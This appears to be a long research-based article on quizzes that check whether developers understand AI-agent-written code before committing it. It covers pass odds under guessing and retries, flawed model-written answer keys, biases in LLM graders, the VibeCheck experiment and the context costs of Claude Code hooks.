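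Recall may be necessary for working with the code, but not sufficient. If a developer can't recognize any part of a change she is about to commit, she probably hasn't read it. But she could recognize all of it and still be unable to predict what it does. A wrong answer about an important fact can therefore be more informative than a right one, though even a competent developer may forget incidental details such as a folder name.

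Leaving the code on the screen during the quiz reduces the role of memory, because developers have to use the code but don't need to have memorized it. White and colleagues did this but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions, so that people couldn't put off reading the code until the quiz. However, the time limit makes reading speed matter more. If the aim is to get developers to read the change, it may be better to give them all the time they need, because they will then have read the code by the time they pass.

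### A way to test any quiz

A researcher could find out what a quiz measures by varying what people read before they take it. The experiment would use several changes that an agent made to a program the participants don't know. The researcher would randomly assign people to read only the agent's summary, only the diff, or both, for the same length of time. Everyone would then take the same quiz from memory, with an answer key that comes from running the code wherever possible.

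After the quiz, all participants would get the full program and work on it without an agent. They could look for a mutation, as in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, or make a small change that hidden tests can check. For the shipping rule, they could make free shipping depend on the price after discounts. Using both tasks would be best, because people who have read the diff may spot a mutation just by remembering the original line. Everyone should start from the same code, because in Balepur and colleagues' extension task, the agent users started with more complete websites, which made the effect of their weaker understanding harder to see.

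The quiz scores and the later work have to be read together:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People who read only the summary do as well on the quiz as those who read both, but worse on the later work | The quiz mostly tests memory of the explanation |
| People who read only the summary do as well as the others on the quiz and the later work | The explanation taught them what the work requires |
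| People who read the diff do better on the quiz, and higher scores go with better work | The quiz measures a useful understanding of the code |
| People who read the diff do better on the quiz, but scores don't predict the work | The questions require reading the code but cover the wrong details |

The second row is important because a high score from the summary alone doesn't prove that a quiz is bad. A good explanation may give people a real understanding of the change. The quiz should test whether they can use what they remember.

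Some of the summaries should contain a deliberate mistake, such as the claim that orders of exactly €50 ship free. People who have read only the summary can't detect it. But if people who have also read the diff repeat the mistake, they are relying on the summary despite having seen code that contradicts it. Their wrong answers would show this more clearly than right answers to questions where the summary and code agree.

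The researcher should also check whether quiz scores predict how well people do the later work within each group. Reading the diff may improve both the scores and the work, so the two could appear related across the whole experiment even if scores didn't predict performance among those who had read it. A short programming test beforehand, like the one Balepur and colleagues used, would help separate understanding of this change from general skill.

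Such an experiment would need more people than most existing ones. A researcher needs about 64 people per group, or 192 across all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Balepur and colleagues had 27 per group, enough to reliably detect only large differences. A team that can't recruit 192 people could still screen its questions on a few colleagues who have read only the agent's summary, just as it could with a second model. That wouldn't show whether the scores predict later work.

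## How can a check pass people who do not understand and fail people who do?

Even when a quiz's questions are well chosen, a developer who doesn't understand the code can pass by guessing, getting the answers from a model or repeating the agent's error. A developer who does understand it can fail because the answer key is wrong or the grader doesn't recognize a correct answer.

### Guessing and retries

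Suppose a gate asks three questions with four options each and requires three correct answers. A developer who picks at random has a 1 in 4 chance on each question, so she passes with a probability of

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or 1.6%.

Most developers know something about the change, though. If a developer knows a share k of the material and guesses the rest, her chance of answering a four-option question correctly is k + (1 − k)/4. With k = 0.8, that is 0.85, and her chance of getting all three questions right is 0.85³, or 61%. With k = 0.5, it is 0.625 per question, and she passes 24% of the time.

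Retries raise these figures quickly. If she can take up to five quizzes, each with new questions, she stays blocked only if she fails all five. If P is her chance of passing one quiz, her chance of passing at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − P)⁵.

| Share of the material she knows | One quiz | Up to five fresh quizzes | Up to four attempts at the same questions, if she learns which answers were wrong |
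|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 24% | 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| 95% | 89% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Repeating the same questions is weaker still, because each wrong answer rules out an option, and by the fourth attempt only the correct options remain. Everyone who keeps trying passes, so a pass shows only persistence. IslandBytes' gate has this weakness because it allows unlimited attempts at the same questions. If a tool reveals the correct answers after a failure and then repeats the questions, even the second attempt tests only memory.

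A team can calculate how much a pass should raise its confidence in a developer. Suppose half of its developers know 80% of the material and have a 61% chance of passing a single quiz, while the other half know 50% and have a 24% chance. If a developer passes, the chance that she is in the better-informed half rises from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.24), or 72%. If everyone can take up to five quizzes and needs to pass only one, a pass raises that chance only to 57%.

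Requiring every answer to be correct also fails many people who know most of the material. Of those who know 80% of it, 39% fail the first quiz. Accepting two correct answers out of three cuts that figure to 6%, but lets through 68% of the people who know only half. More questions can reduce both errors. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 82% of the people who know 80% of the material pass, as do 21% of those who know half.

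These figures assume that a developer either knows an answer or guesses blindly. In practice, she may rule out an option or two, or she may hold a misconception that leads her to a wrong answer. Fresh quizzes on a small diff will also overlap. A retry can be legitimate, because someone who fails, rereads the code and then passes may have learned what the gate was meant to teach her.

People who claim to understand code often fail a short quiz on it. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 assessments of Java code. Participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of cases but got at least half of the answers right in only 50.2%. With three four-option questions, passing took at least two correct answers,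 which a random guesser would get 16% of the time. The gap probably reflects some overconfidence, but some people may also have passed by luck, or understood the code and failed because a question confused them.

### Getting the answers from a model

When dkamm announced PR Quiz on Hacker News, several commenters thought of having AI answer the questions. One joked that the following week's new tool would be a GitHub Action that takes the quizzes. Another asked why anyone would trust a model to produce the correct answers. Better models can write more accurate answer keys, but they can also answer more of the questions for the person being quizzed.

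In early 2024, having an AI model answer the check would still have been risky. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes typical of novices when answering questions about code they had written.

Newer models do much better. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the output of 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, for a given input without running the code or using other tools. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 93% of the time for inputs that needed a shorter run and 77% for inputs that needed a longer one. It did worse when it had to give the values of several variables partway through a run (65.5%), and with reasoning set to minimal it scored only 46.2% even on the shorter runs. On one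 routine from a widely used Python library, the best model answered only six of 120 questions correctly. So models that can only read the code still get some questions about a running program wrong, but a coding agent can run the program and copy the result.

People can also have a model answer questions about the wider project, with some success. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 Python projects, and most of the questions require knowledge of more than one file. The best system, GPT-5.1 working as an agent, scored 70.8 out of 100 for the overall quality of its answers and 12.3 out of 20 for correctness alone. The six models did best on questions about why the developers had chosen a design, though a quiz writer might expect these to need a human most. Comments and documentation often state the reason, which may explain the result. Questions about the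 diff alone are probably even easier for a model, since *Diff-XYZ* (2025) reports that leading models were strong at basic tasks with diffs.

A correct answer from an unsupervised developer is therefore weak evidence that she worked it out herself. A team can respond in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Ban AI during the quiz.** The rule is cheap to announce but hard to enforce, as Shen and Tamkin found when about a third of one comparison group used AI anyway. Enforcing it means watching people's screens, which most developers would resent. It also takes away a tool they would normally use to explore unfamiliar code.
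- **Have the developer explain the change to a colleague.** It is hard to pass off a model's answer as one's own when the next question depends on it. *AutoMCQ* describes such questioning as effective in programming courses but slow and expensive to scale. The colleague must also know the code well enough to notice a plausible wrong answer, and a nervous developer, or one speaking a second language, may explain badly what she understands well.
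- **Set a time limit.** A model usually reads a diff faster than a person does, so a limit short enough to discourage delegation also fails careful readers.

This matters little when a developer quizzes herself, since she gains nothing by delegating the answers, but it becomes a bigger problem as the reward for passing grows.

### When the answer key is wrong

When the agent that wrote the free-shipping rule also writes the quiz, the answer key can repeat the mistake in the agent's explanation, which says "€50 or more" although the code requires more than €50. A developer who noticed this in the code then fails the question, while one who read only the explanation passes. The developer who failed may conclude that the safest answer is whatever the agent said.

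People can easily make the same mistake. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners read a description of a task and then predicted what AI-written code would output. Of the 32 participants, 29 at least once gave the output the description had led them to expect when the code did something else. Only three said they had made mistakes by assuming the code worked as described. An answer key based on the description would have marked those wrong answers correct.

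A model can also describe faulty code correctly and still approve it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade short Python programs that another model had written. One task was to merge time ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs got high marks from the visible tests and the judge combined, but failed tests that neither the judge nor the model that wrote the programs could see. A typical program merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4, which don't touch. The judge found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks.

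Gozel then had the judge solve each task before grading, and accept only programs that matched its solution. This eliminated the problem on the task with the ranges. On a second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high marks rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. These results come from only four small tasks, two of which showed no effect, but the same problem applies to multiple-choice quizzes, which also compare each answer with one that a model chose beforehand. If the model gets a question wrong, the quiz will reject correct answers to it.

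One remedy is to have a second model answer the questions and discard those on which the two models disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from a general test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

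Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, two models are equivalent to about 1.7. A second model is a useful filter, but two models can agree and both be wrong.

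Disagreement between the models and the answer key is more informative, because it shows a person which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, reviewed every exam question that at most one model had answered according to the key. It found that the key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. A team could check its quiz questions this way, though the method misses errors that the models share with the key.

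Running the code to get the answer key keeps the agent's mistaken beliefs out of it, but only for the cases that somebody thinks to run. The visible tests in Gozel's experiment included ranges that touch but none with a gap of one, so the faulty programs passed. In the shop, orders of €40 and €60 would give the same results with either rule, and only an order of exactly €50 would show the difference.

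Some errors will remain, so developers need a way to dispute a question. AutoMCQ adds the option "This question doesn't seem right" to its questions, and a student who chooses it can prompt the lecturer to check. Its developers don't trust a model to get every question right, so they use the questions only to help students learn, not for grades. IslandBytes describes no way to dispute a question, so a developer who meets a wrong answer key has to find the answer the tool expects or push a new commit to get other questions.

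Somebody has to review the disputes, and some developers will dispute questions just because they can't answer them. Asking for a reason discourages this. The developer at the shop could write, "An order of exactly €50 is still charged for shipping," and a colleague or a program could test that claim in seconds. If she was right, she would deserve a pass, because she has shown that she can predict what the code does. She would also have found a bug, since the shop wanted free shipping from €50.

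### Grading explanations

Free-text questions give people no options to guess from, but the answers need a grader. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they also pass some people who do not understand the code and fail some who do.

Models that grade answers sometimes reward length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested models on 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three of the models preferred the longer answers overall. When the shorter answer did leave something out, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. But a developer who pads a thin explanation may still gain from it, particularly if a model writes the padding.

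Polished explanations can also earn credit for reasoning they lack. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), experts and a model graded AI-written explanations of steps in logic problems. They gave similar marks for clarity, but the experts gave an average of 1.66 out of 4 for how well the explanations related a step to intermediate goals, while the model gave 2.47. A comparable explanation of code would read fluently but leave out why a retry can charge a customer twice.

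Judges also reject good answers. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared human and model grades for students' mathematical proofs. Two human assistants agreed on a proof's quality in 87% of cases, while the model agreed with the more senior assistant in 67%. The model marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. Similarly, an experienced developer might explain the payment fault as "Retries aren't idempotent, so a slow reply means a double charge." That explanation is correct and complete for anyone who knows the term "idempotent", but a judge that expects every step may mark it as incomplete.

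Which error is more common depends on the judge and the task. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models as judges, mostly on problems with definite answers. For its three best judges, 60% to 65% of mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. By contrast, *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) reports that 79 pieces of student code in a programming course averaged 60 points from its AI system and 81 from human graders. If the pass mark were 70, a submission with these average scores would pass with the human graders and fail with the AI. The two sets of scores showed no reliable correlation.

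A judge of explanations also has to understand the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why models misjudged whether code was correct. When models rejected correct code, they had most often (33%) made something up, such as by criticising statements that weren't in the code. When they accepted faulty code, they had most often (37%) missed wrong behaviour. They also overrated AI-written code more often than human-written code, which is a drawback in a quiz about an agent's work.

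Specific criteria seem to help. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that agreement with human graders ranges from high to poor, depending on the rubric, the prompt and the subject. Balepur and colleagues got unusually high agreement between their judge and a human, 0.96 out of a possible 1, by breaking the requirements for their students' websites into 15 small rules, such as whether the page is centred horizontally. The judge graded code, so the figure may not carry over to explanations. Still, "Does the answer say that an order of exactly €50 pays for shipping?" leaves less room for style to sway the judge than "Does she understand the change?"

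Some researchers grade explanations without a judge. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) describes a method by Smith and Zilles in which a model turns a student's explanation into code, and tests then check whether that code behaves like the original. If the original makes shipping free only above €50 and the developer writes "Shipping is free from €50," a test with an order of exactly €50 exposes her mistake. Length and polish do not raise the score. But the model may fill in details she left out, and a line-by-line paraphrase can pass without showing that she knows what the code is for. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* therefore also matches each part of an explanation to the lines it describes. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) restricts the answer to a function name, such as "free_shipping_above_50", which leaves no room for padding or line-by-line paraphrase. Neither method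 suits questions about trade-offs, because tests cannot confirm the reasons for a choice.

### Pass rates as targets

Dkamm said on Hacker News that companies would love to track reviewers' quiz scores. Another commenter would consider firing developers who often failed, and someone replied that those developers would have AI take the quiz. The exchange illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it.

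Individual pass rates are too noisy to use in decisions about staff. If two developers both know 80% of the material and each takes 20 of the three-question quizzes, each will pass about 12 on average, but luck alone will separate them by three or more passes about 40% of the time. A developer who works on payment code also gets harder questions than one who adjusts button colours, so ranking developers by pass rate gives them a reason to avoid the work where understanding matters most.

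Pass rates for a whole team, which Tavantzis and colleagues prefer, do less harm to individuals but can also mislead. A team whose manager wants a higher rate can study the code more closely, but it can also ask easier questions, allow more retries and choose a more lenient judge. The rate can rise this way without anyone cheating, if the team keeps whichever quiz settings produce the best pass rate. A program in Gozel's experiment made the same kind of selection by keeping the highest-scoring solutions and building on them. By the last round, the average score on the task with the ranges was at least 0.96 out of 1, but the solutions passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests.

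A rise from 60% to 95% could therefore mean better understanding, easier questions or more help from AI. To find out which, the team could ask a few developers to explain recent changes to a colleague or look for a mutation, without using the results in staff evaluations.

There is a case for incentives, however. One commenter on dkamm's post had only seen engineers take reviews seriously when bugs and outages affected their bonus or their job. Those incentives depend on how the software performs, and without understanding the code, that is harder to improve than a quiz score. But outages are rare and often have several causes, so they too are a crude way to judge one person.

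## Does having to answer first improve what developers can do later?

Answering questions about generated code may help a developer work with it later, even if her quiz score is a poor measure of what she understands. Most of the evidence that thinking about generated code helps, such as Qiao and colleagues' finding on inspecting it, comes from people who chose to do so. The most direct experiment on a gate assigned people at random, and those who had to explain the AI's code before using it were much more likely to repair their program later without AI. However, the gate's question was so similar to the repair task that it may have given away part of the answer.

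### The VibeCheck experiment

Sankaranarayanan (2026) recruited 78 novices in the United States for *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. Of these, 53 were undergraduates and 25 were recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They could write a loop and a function in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a course scheduler where students could log in, browse courses, enrol and get a warning if two courses overlapped.

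Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The first worked by hand with React's official documentation. The second used the code editor Cursor with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could insert its code with one click. The third had the same editor and model, plus an extension called VibeCheck. Whenever the AI's code would add at least two lines or 50 characters at once, VibeCheck blocked it until the participant had explained it. If someone tried to get around the block by editing the file directly, the extension undid the change.

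The gate asked participants to explain the "causal logic" of the code and how it handled state updates. State is the information a program keeps while it runs, such as the list of courses a student has chosen. A second model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5. The rubric comes from the SOLO taxonomy, which educators use to classify answers by how well they connect ideas.

| Score | What the explanation does | Example, paraphrased |
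|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or misses the point | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature but doesn't connect it to anything | A function sends the course's ID to the database, then the page changes |
| 3 (pass) | Explains how the parts interact and why the code works | The program waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the two stay in step |
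| 4 | Begins to consider unusual cases or limitations | The error handling prevents outdated data on the page if the request fails, but a timeout might be a problem |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the wider design | The page shows the course immediately and removes it again if the request fails, so page and database end up consistent |

Anyone who scored below 3 got two or three guiding questions, which were not supposed to reveal the answer, and had to try again. On average, participants met the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they repeated their prompt or the names of variables without explaining what caused what.

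After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off both the AI and the gate and put a fault into each program. The original code waited for the server's reply after a student enrolled in a course, and undid the enrolment on the page if the request had failed. The faulty code did neither, so a course could appear on the page and then vanish when the student refreshed it. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

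| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished program on 12 automated tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate had no clear effect on the quality of the programs, since the difference of 3.3 points between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). It slowed building by about 16 minutes compared with unrestricted AI, but people with the gate still finished about 24 minutes sooner than those working by hand.

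According to the paper, 72% of participants who used the gate initially described it as annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those who repaired the fault said it was the only reason they knew where to look. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people in groups of 26 and 16, so some participants may not have answered. One participant had been about to click "Apply" and move on when the gate made them realize they didn't know why the state was updating. Another tended to give circular explanations and later failed to repair the fault.

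### How certain is the difference?

The gap in repairs between the two AI groups is 38 percentage points, but with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 63 points (a rough 95% confidence interval). Even a 14-point gap would matter to a team that has to maintain its code.

Sankaranarayanan tested only whether the three groups differed overall, using a chi-square test. This test compares the observed counts with those expected if all groups were equally likely to succeed. The paper reports a value of 13.8, but the published counts give about 12.7. The conclusion is the same either way, because a value of 12.7 or more would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments.

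Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between the two AI groups. This is good evidence of a difference in this experiment, but it depends on a few people. If three of the 16 people who succeeded with the gate had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment can't show that the gate brought people up to the level of those who wrote their code by hand. The success rate with the gate was 8 percentage points lower, but the interval runs from 33 points lower to 18 points higher. The two groups may also have had different repair tasks. The paper states that everyone in the AI groups had built a working enrolment system before the fault went in, but it doesn't state this about the people working by hand, who had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out. Some of them may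 have had to repair an unfinished program, while others may have had less code to search.

Sankaranarayanan also expresses the results as "epistemic debt", using the formula

debt = score of the finished program − repair success rate

This gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points with unrestricted AI, 27.6 with the gate and −4.0 by hand. But the difference doesn't measure missing understanding, because the first number is the average share of tests passed and the second is the share of people who succeeded at a separate repair task. An easier repair task would lower every group's "debt" even if its members understood their programs no better. The repair counts alone are more informative than this difference.

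### Did the gate teach understanding or point to the fault?

The gate's question and the planted fault both concerned how the code handled state updates. The rubric's example of a passing explanation describes waiting for the database to confirm, which is the step Sankaranarayanan later removed. The top-scoring example includes the other missing part, undoing the change after a failed request. Participants may not have seen these examples, but the judge's feedback could have drawn their attention to the same steps. In one case shown in the paper, the feedback was that the participant's explanation lacked the link between the request to the server and the state update.

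So participants in this group had practised explaining the mechanism that later broke, which may well be why so many of them said the gate had shown them where to look. The unrestricted group mostly searched the visible parts of the page, such as buttons, instead of the code that communicated with the server.

The help is still useful. If a gate requires the developer at the online shop to explain what happens when the bank's reply never arrives, she will have a good idea where to look when customers complain about double charges. But her answer won't help her discover why customers still pay for shipping on an order of exactly €50. A team that can guess which parts of a change are likely to fail could deliberately ask about those parts. However, the experiment doesn't show that explaining one part of a program prepares people for faults in other parts. A second fault, for instance in the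 code that detects overlapping courses, would have tested this.

It is also unclear which part of the gate helped. People in that group had to stop, read the code, write an explanation and respond to feedback, so they spent longer on the program. Sankaranarayanan calls the gate the only difference between the AI groups, but concedes that the delay may have contributed. A group that waited just as long with the code on the screen, without explaining anything, could have shown how much the delay mattered. A group that wrote ungraded explanations could have shown whether the grading mattered. Without such groups, a team can't tell whether it needs the second model, whose judgments may be unreliable, or only the pause.

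Asking for explanations may have helped the people who used unrestricted AI. The six who later repaired the fault had sent the AI an average of 4.2 prompts asking for explanations while building, such as why it had used a certain React feature. Those who failed had sent an average of 0.4. Successful participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used AI in a similar way, but people in both studies chose for themselves how to work, so neither result shows that asking for explanations caused the success.

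Withholding the solution may not be enough to improve learning. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a paper on designing programming courses, describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students solved a programming task without AI, with a general-purpose model, or with an AI tutor that gave advice but left them to produce the solution. Both AI groups got better exercise scores and felt less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither measurably learned more or understood the material better.

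### What the experiment leaves open

The study's stated limitations include the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know researchers are observing them. Participants with the gate may have tried harder for this reason. Sankaranarayanan made the feedback look like ordinary editor warnings to reduce the effect, but all participants still knew they were in a study.

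Another objection is that the repair task measured debugging skill rather than understanding. Sankaranarayanan replies that participants only had to restore something their own program had already contained. But none of the 12 automated tests made a request fail, so a program could pass them all without containing code to undo a failed enrolment. Some participants may therefore have had to write that code for the first time. Random assignment helps because it tends to spread skilled debuggers evenly across the groups, but it does so imperfectly with 26 people per group, and the paper reports no test of debugging skill beforehand.

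The whole session lasted two hours, and participants repaired the code immediately after the building phase. Nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until the next day, or through the months in which comprehension debt accumulates. The participants also worked with a 2024 model that added code in pieces, so the gate could stop them at each piece. A current agent can change several files in one run, and explaining all of those changes at once is a different task.

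Sankaranarayanan has published the extension, the programming task, the tests and the study protocol, so other researchers could repeat the experiment. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Why answering might help even when the score means little

Research on learning suggests two reasons a quiz could help a developer even if her score is a poor measure of what she knows, and Sankaranarayanan relies on both.

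The first is retrieval practice. People tend to remember something longer if they have to recall it and put it in their own words than if they just reread it. The psychologist Robert Bjork, whose 1994 work Sankaranarayanan cites, calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down while they learn but help them retain more. On this account, a developer who closes the diff and tries to recall what happens after a failed payment may benefit even if she gets it wrong, as long as she then learns the right answer.

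The second is the self-explanation effect, for which Sankaranarayanan cites a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues. Chi's team had students think aloud while studying worked examples of physics problems, and those who later solved problems well had explained more of the steps to themselves. Explaining requires people to connect the steps, and they may notice a gap when they can't. A developer might read "retry up to three times" without objection, but wonder about duplicate charges when she has to explain how the payment server treats a second request. Chi's team compared stronger and weaker students and didn't assign anyone to explain, so the study alone doesn't establish that explaining caused the better results.

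Retrieval practice and self-explanation call for different quizzes. To practise retrieval, a developer has to answer without looking at the code, ideally after some time has passed. Berdy's daily questions, which can return after days or weeks, come closer to this than a quiz just before a commit. A developer practising self-explanation can look at the code, but has to explain why it works. The VibeCheck gate mainly exercised self-explanation, since people could read the code before they answered. Its repair task also came too soon to show much about long-term memory, where retrieval practice should help most.

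Neither reason applies if she only reads the agent's explanation, which may even make her less critical. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 34 participants decided whether to accept a code change after seeing AI feedback with different amounts of explanation. More explanation increased their trust in the tool. The experiment didn't compare this effect for correct and incorrect feedback, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

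### Questions that interrupt a quick "yes"

A quiz may also help simply by keeping a developer from approving a change on first impression. Researchers call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function. It makes people stop and think before they can proceed, for example by having them answer a question before they see the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision.

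*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarizes the best-known experiment, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forcing functions on 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. The forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, whereas explanations from the AI did not. Even with forcing functions, participants still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

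The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they tend to engage in effortful thinking. A gate may therefore be least helpful to the developers who are most inclined to approve code without thinking about it. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required field, and that a team that judges such measures only by user satisfaction will tend to discard those that work. These are reasonable inferences from the 2021 results, but the participants in that experiment weren't reviewing code.

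A newer experiment comes closer to the work of supervising an agent, because people had to evaluate an AI's plan as well as its output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, participants did one of four things:

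- one group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed
- one group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed
- one group answered both questions
- one group just clicked "Proceed"

Nobody graded the answers, so the experiment tests whether having to answer helps even without a score. People asked about assumptions judged the drafts most accurately, and those asked the what-if question did so least accurately. These two groups differed significantly in both accuracy (p = 0.04) and acceptance of faulty work (p = 0.008), but no group differed significantly from the one that only clicked "Proceed". The paper's conclusion that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance is therefore based on a comparison with the what-if question, which may have been slightly worse than asking no question.

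An analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even that. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group without a question, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe it as consistent with the main results. The appendix may accidentally show the probability of a wrong judgment instead of a right one. That would make the order of all four groups match the main results, and explain why the tasks with errors look easier in the appendix but harder in the main text. If so, the question about assumptions did help. But the appendix also gives two very different p-values for the comparison with the no-question group, 0.002 and 0.33, so the effect will remain unclear until someone checks the data.

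People's opinions weren't a good guide to how well the questions worked. The group that answered both questions found them the most helpful, although it wasn't significantly better than any other group at judging the drafts. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question and the version without one, six preferred the question about assumptions, four the what-if question and one no question. Some liked the questions because they hadn't known where to begin checking a long draft. The person who preferred no question already had a way of reviewing and found that the what-if question "interrupted" their thinking. Others found the question about assumptions redundant when the AI's reasoning was already clear.

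Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) in which novice programmers had to work through the reasoning step by step before they saw the AI's code. This kept them engaged better than the other techniques tested. Like VibeCheck's participants, they were learning to program.

### Would a gate help professional developers?

No trial of a comprehension gate with professional developers seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest is *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), whose 14 participants included six professional software engineers. Participants made changes to a conference management system, once with Claude Code and once with Aporia, an assistant built around design decisions. The researchers examined how well participants understood the result. But the assistants differ in their whole way of working, so comparing them can't isolate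 the effect of having to answer questions before using the code.

Professionals might benefit less than novices. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that a gate could be only extra work for an expert who already has a good mental model of the program. Research on teaching has similarly found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know the subject, which is called the expertise reversal effect.

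On the other hand, experience doesn't stop people from trusting AI too much. Sankaranarayanan cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Professionals can therefore have the problem that a gate is supposed to solve, at least outside programming. The consultants' results don't show whether having to explain their code would help professional developers.

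## What does a check cost, and when is it worth running?

A comprehension check costs a few cents in model fees and takes a few minutes of a developer's time. If it runs in the coding agent's session, it also fills part of the context window the agent needs for its work. The developer's time far outweighs the other two, so choosing which changes to check matters more than making each check cheaper.

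### What a check adds to the agent's context

When the developer at the online shop takes a quiz in her agent's session, the whole quiz becomes part of the conversation, including the instructions for giving it, the diff if the agent rereads it, the questions, her answers and the feedback. The agent's program resends the conversation to the model with each new request, so the quiz stays in the context after she has passed.

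A rule in the project's standing instructions loads in every session, even one that never reaches a commit, but a skill that only the user can start takes up no context until she starts it, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session in Claude Code. An agent can also stop following standing rules during a session. Lane, in *Replacing 800 Lines of AI Agent Instructions with 10-Token Questions*, reports that Claude Code reads all his rules at the start but often breaks the one about staging files by the third or fourth commit. That is one developer's experience, but it is another reason to start the quiz from a hook.

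A hook's script runs outside the model, and only some of its output enters the context. Anthropic documents these cases:

| What the script produces | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A reason for refusing the commit | The model |
| Error text, if the script ends with exit code 2 (which blocks the commit) | The model |
| A field called "additionalContext" | The model |
| A field called "systemMessage" | The developer |
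| Ordinary printed text | Usually only a debug log, but the model at a few events, such as the start of a session |
| Error text, if the script ends with exit code 0 (success) | Never the model |

A script can therefore tell the developer that she has passed and add nothing to the agent's context. It shouldn't add the whole diff to that context, though. If a piece of added context is longer than 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model only the path and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. An agent that doesn't open the file would write questions about only the first part of the change.

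The table below estimates the cost of a five-question quiz on a change to four files. The figures for the hook message and the diff are based on Anthropic's simulated session, where a hook message takes 100 to 120 tokens and an edit takes 400 to 600. The other figures are rough guesses.

| Item | One check | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz instructions, loaded once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hook message refusing the commit | 100 | 1,000 |
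| Diff, read again | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Questions and options | 600 | 6,000 |
| Developer's answers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feedback | 400 | 4,000 |
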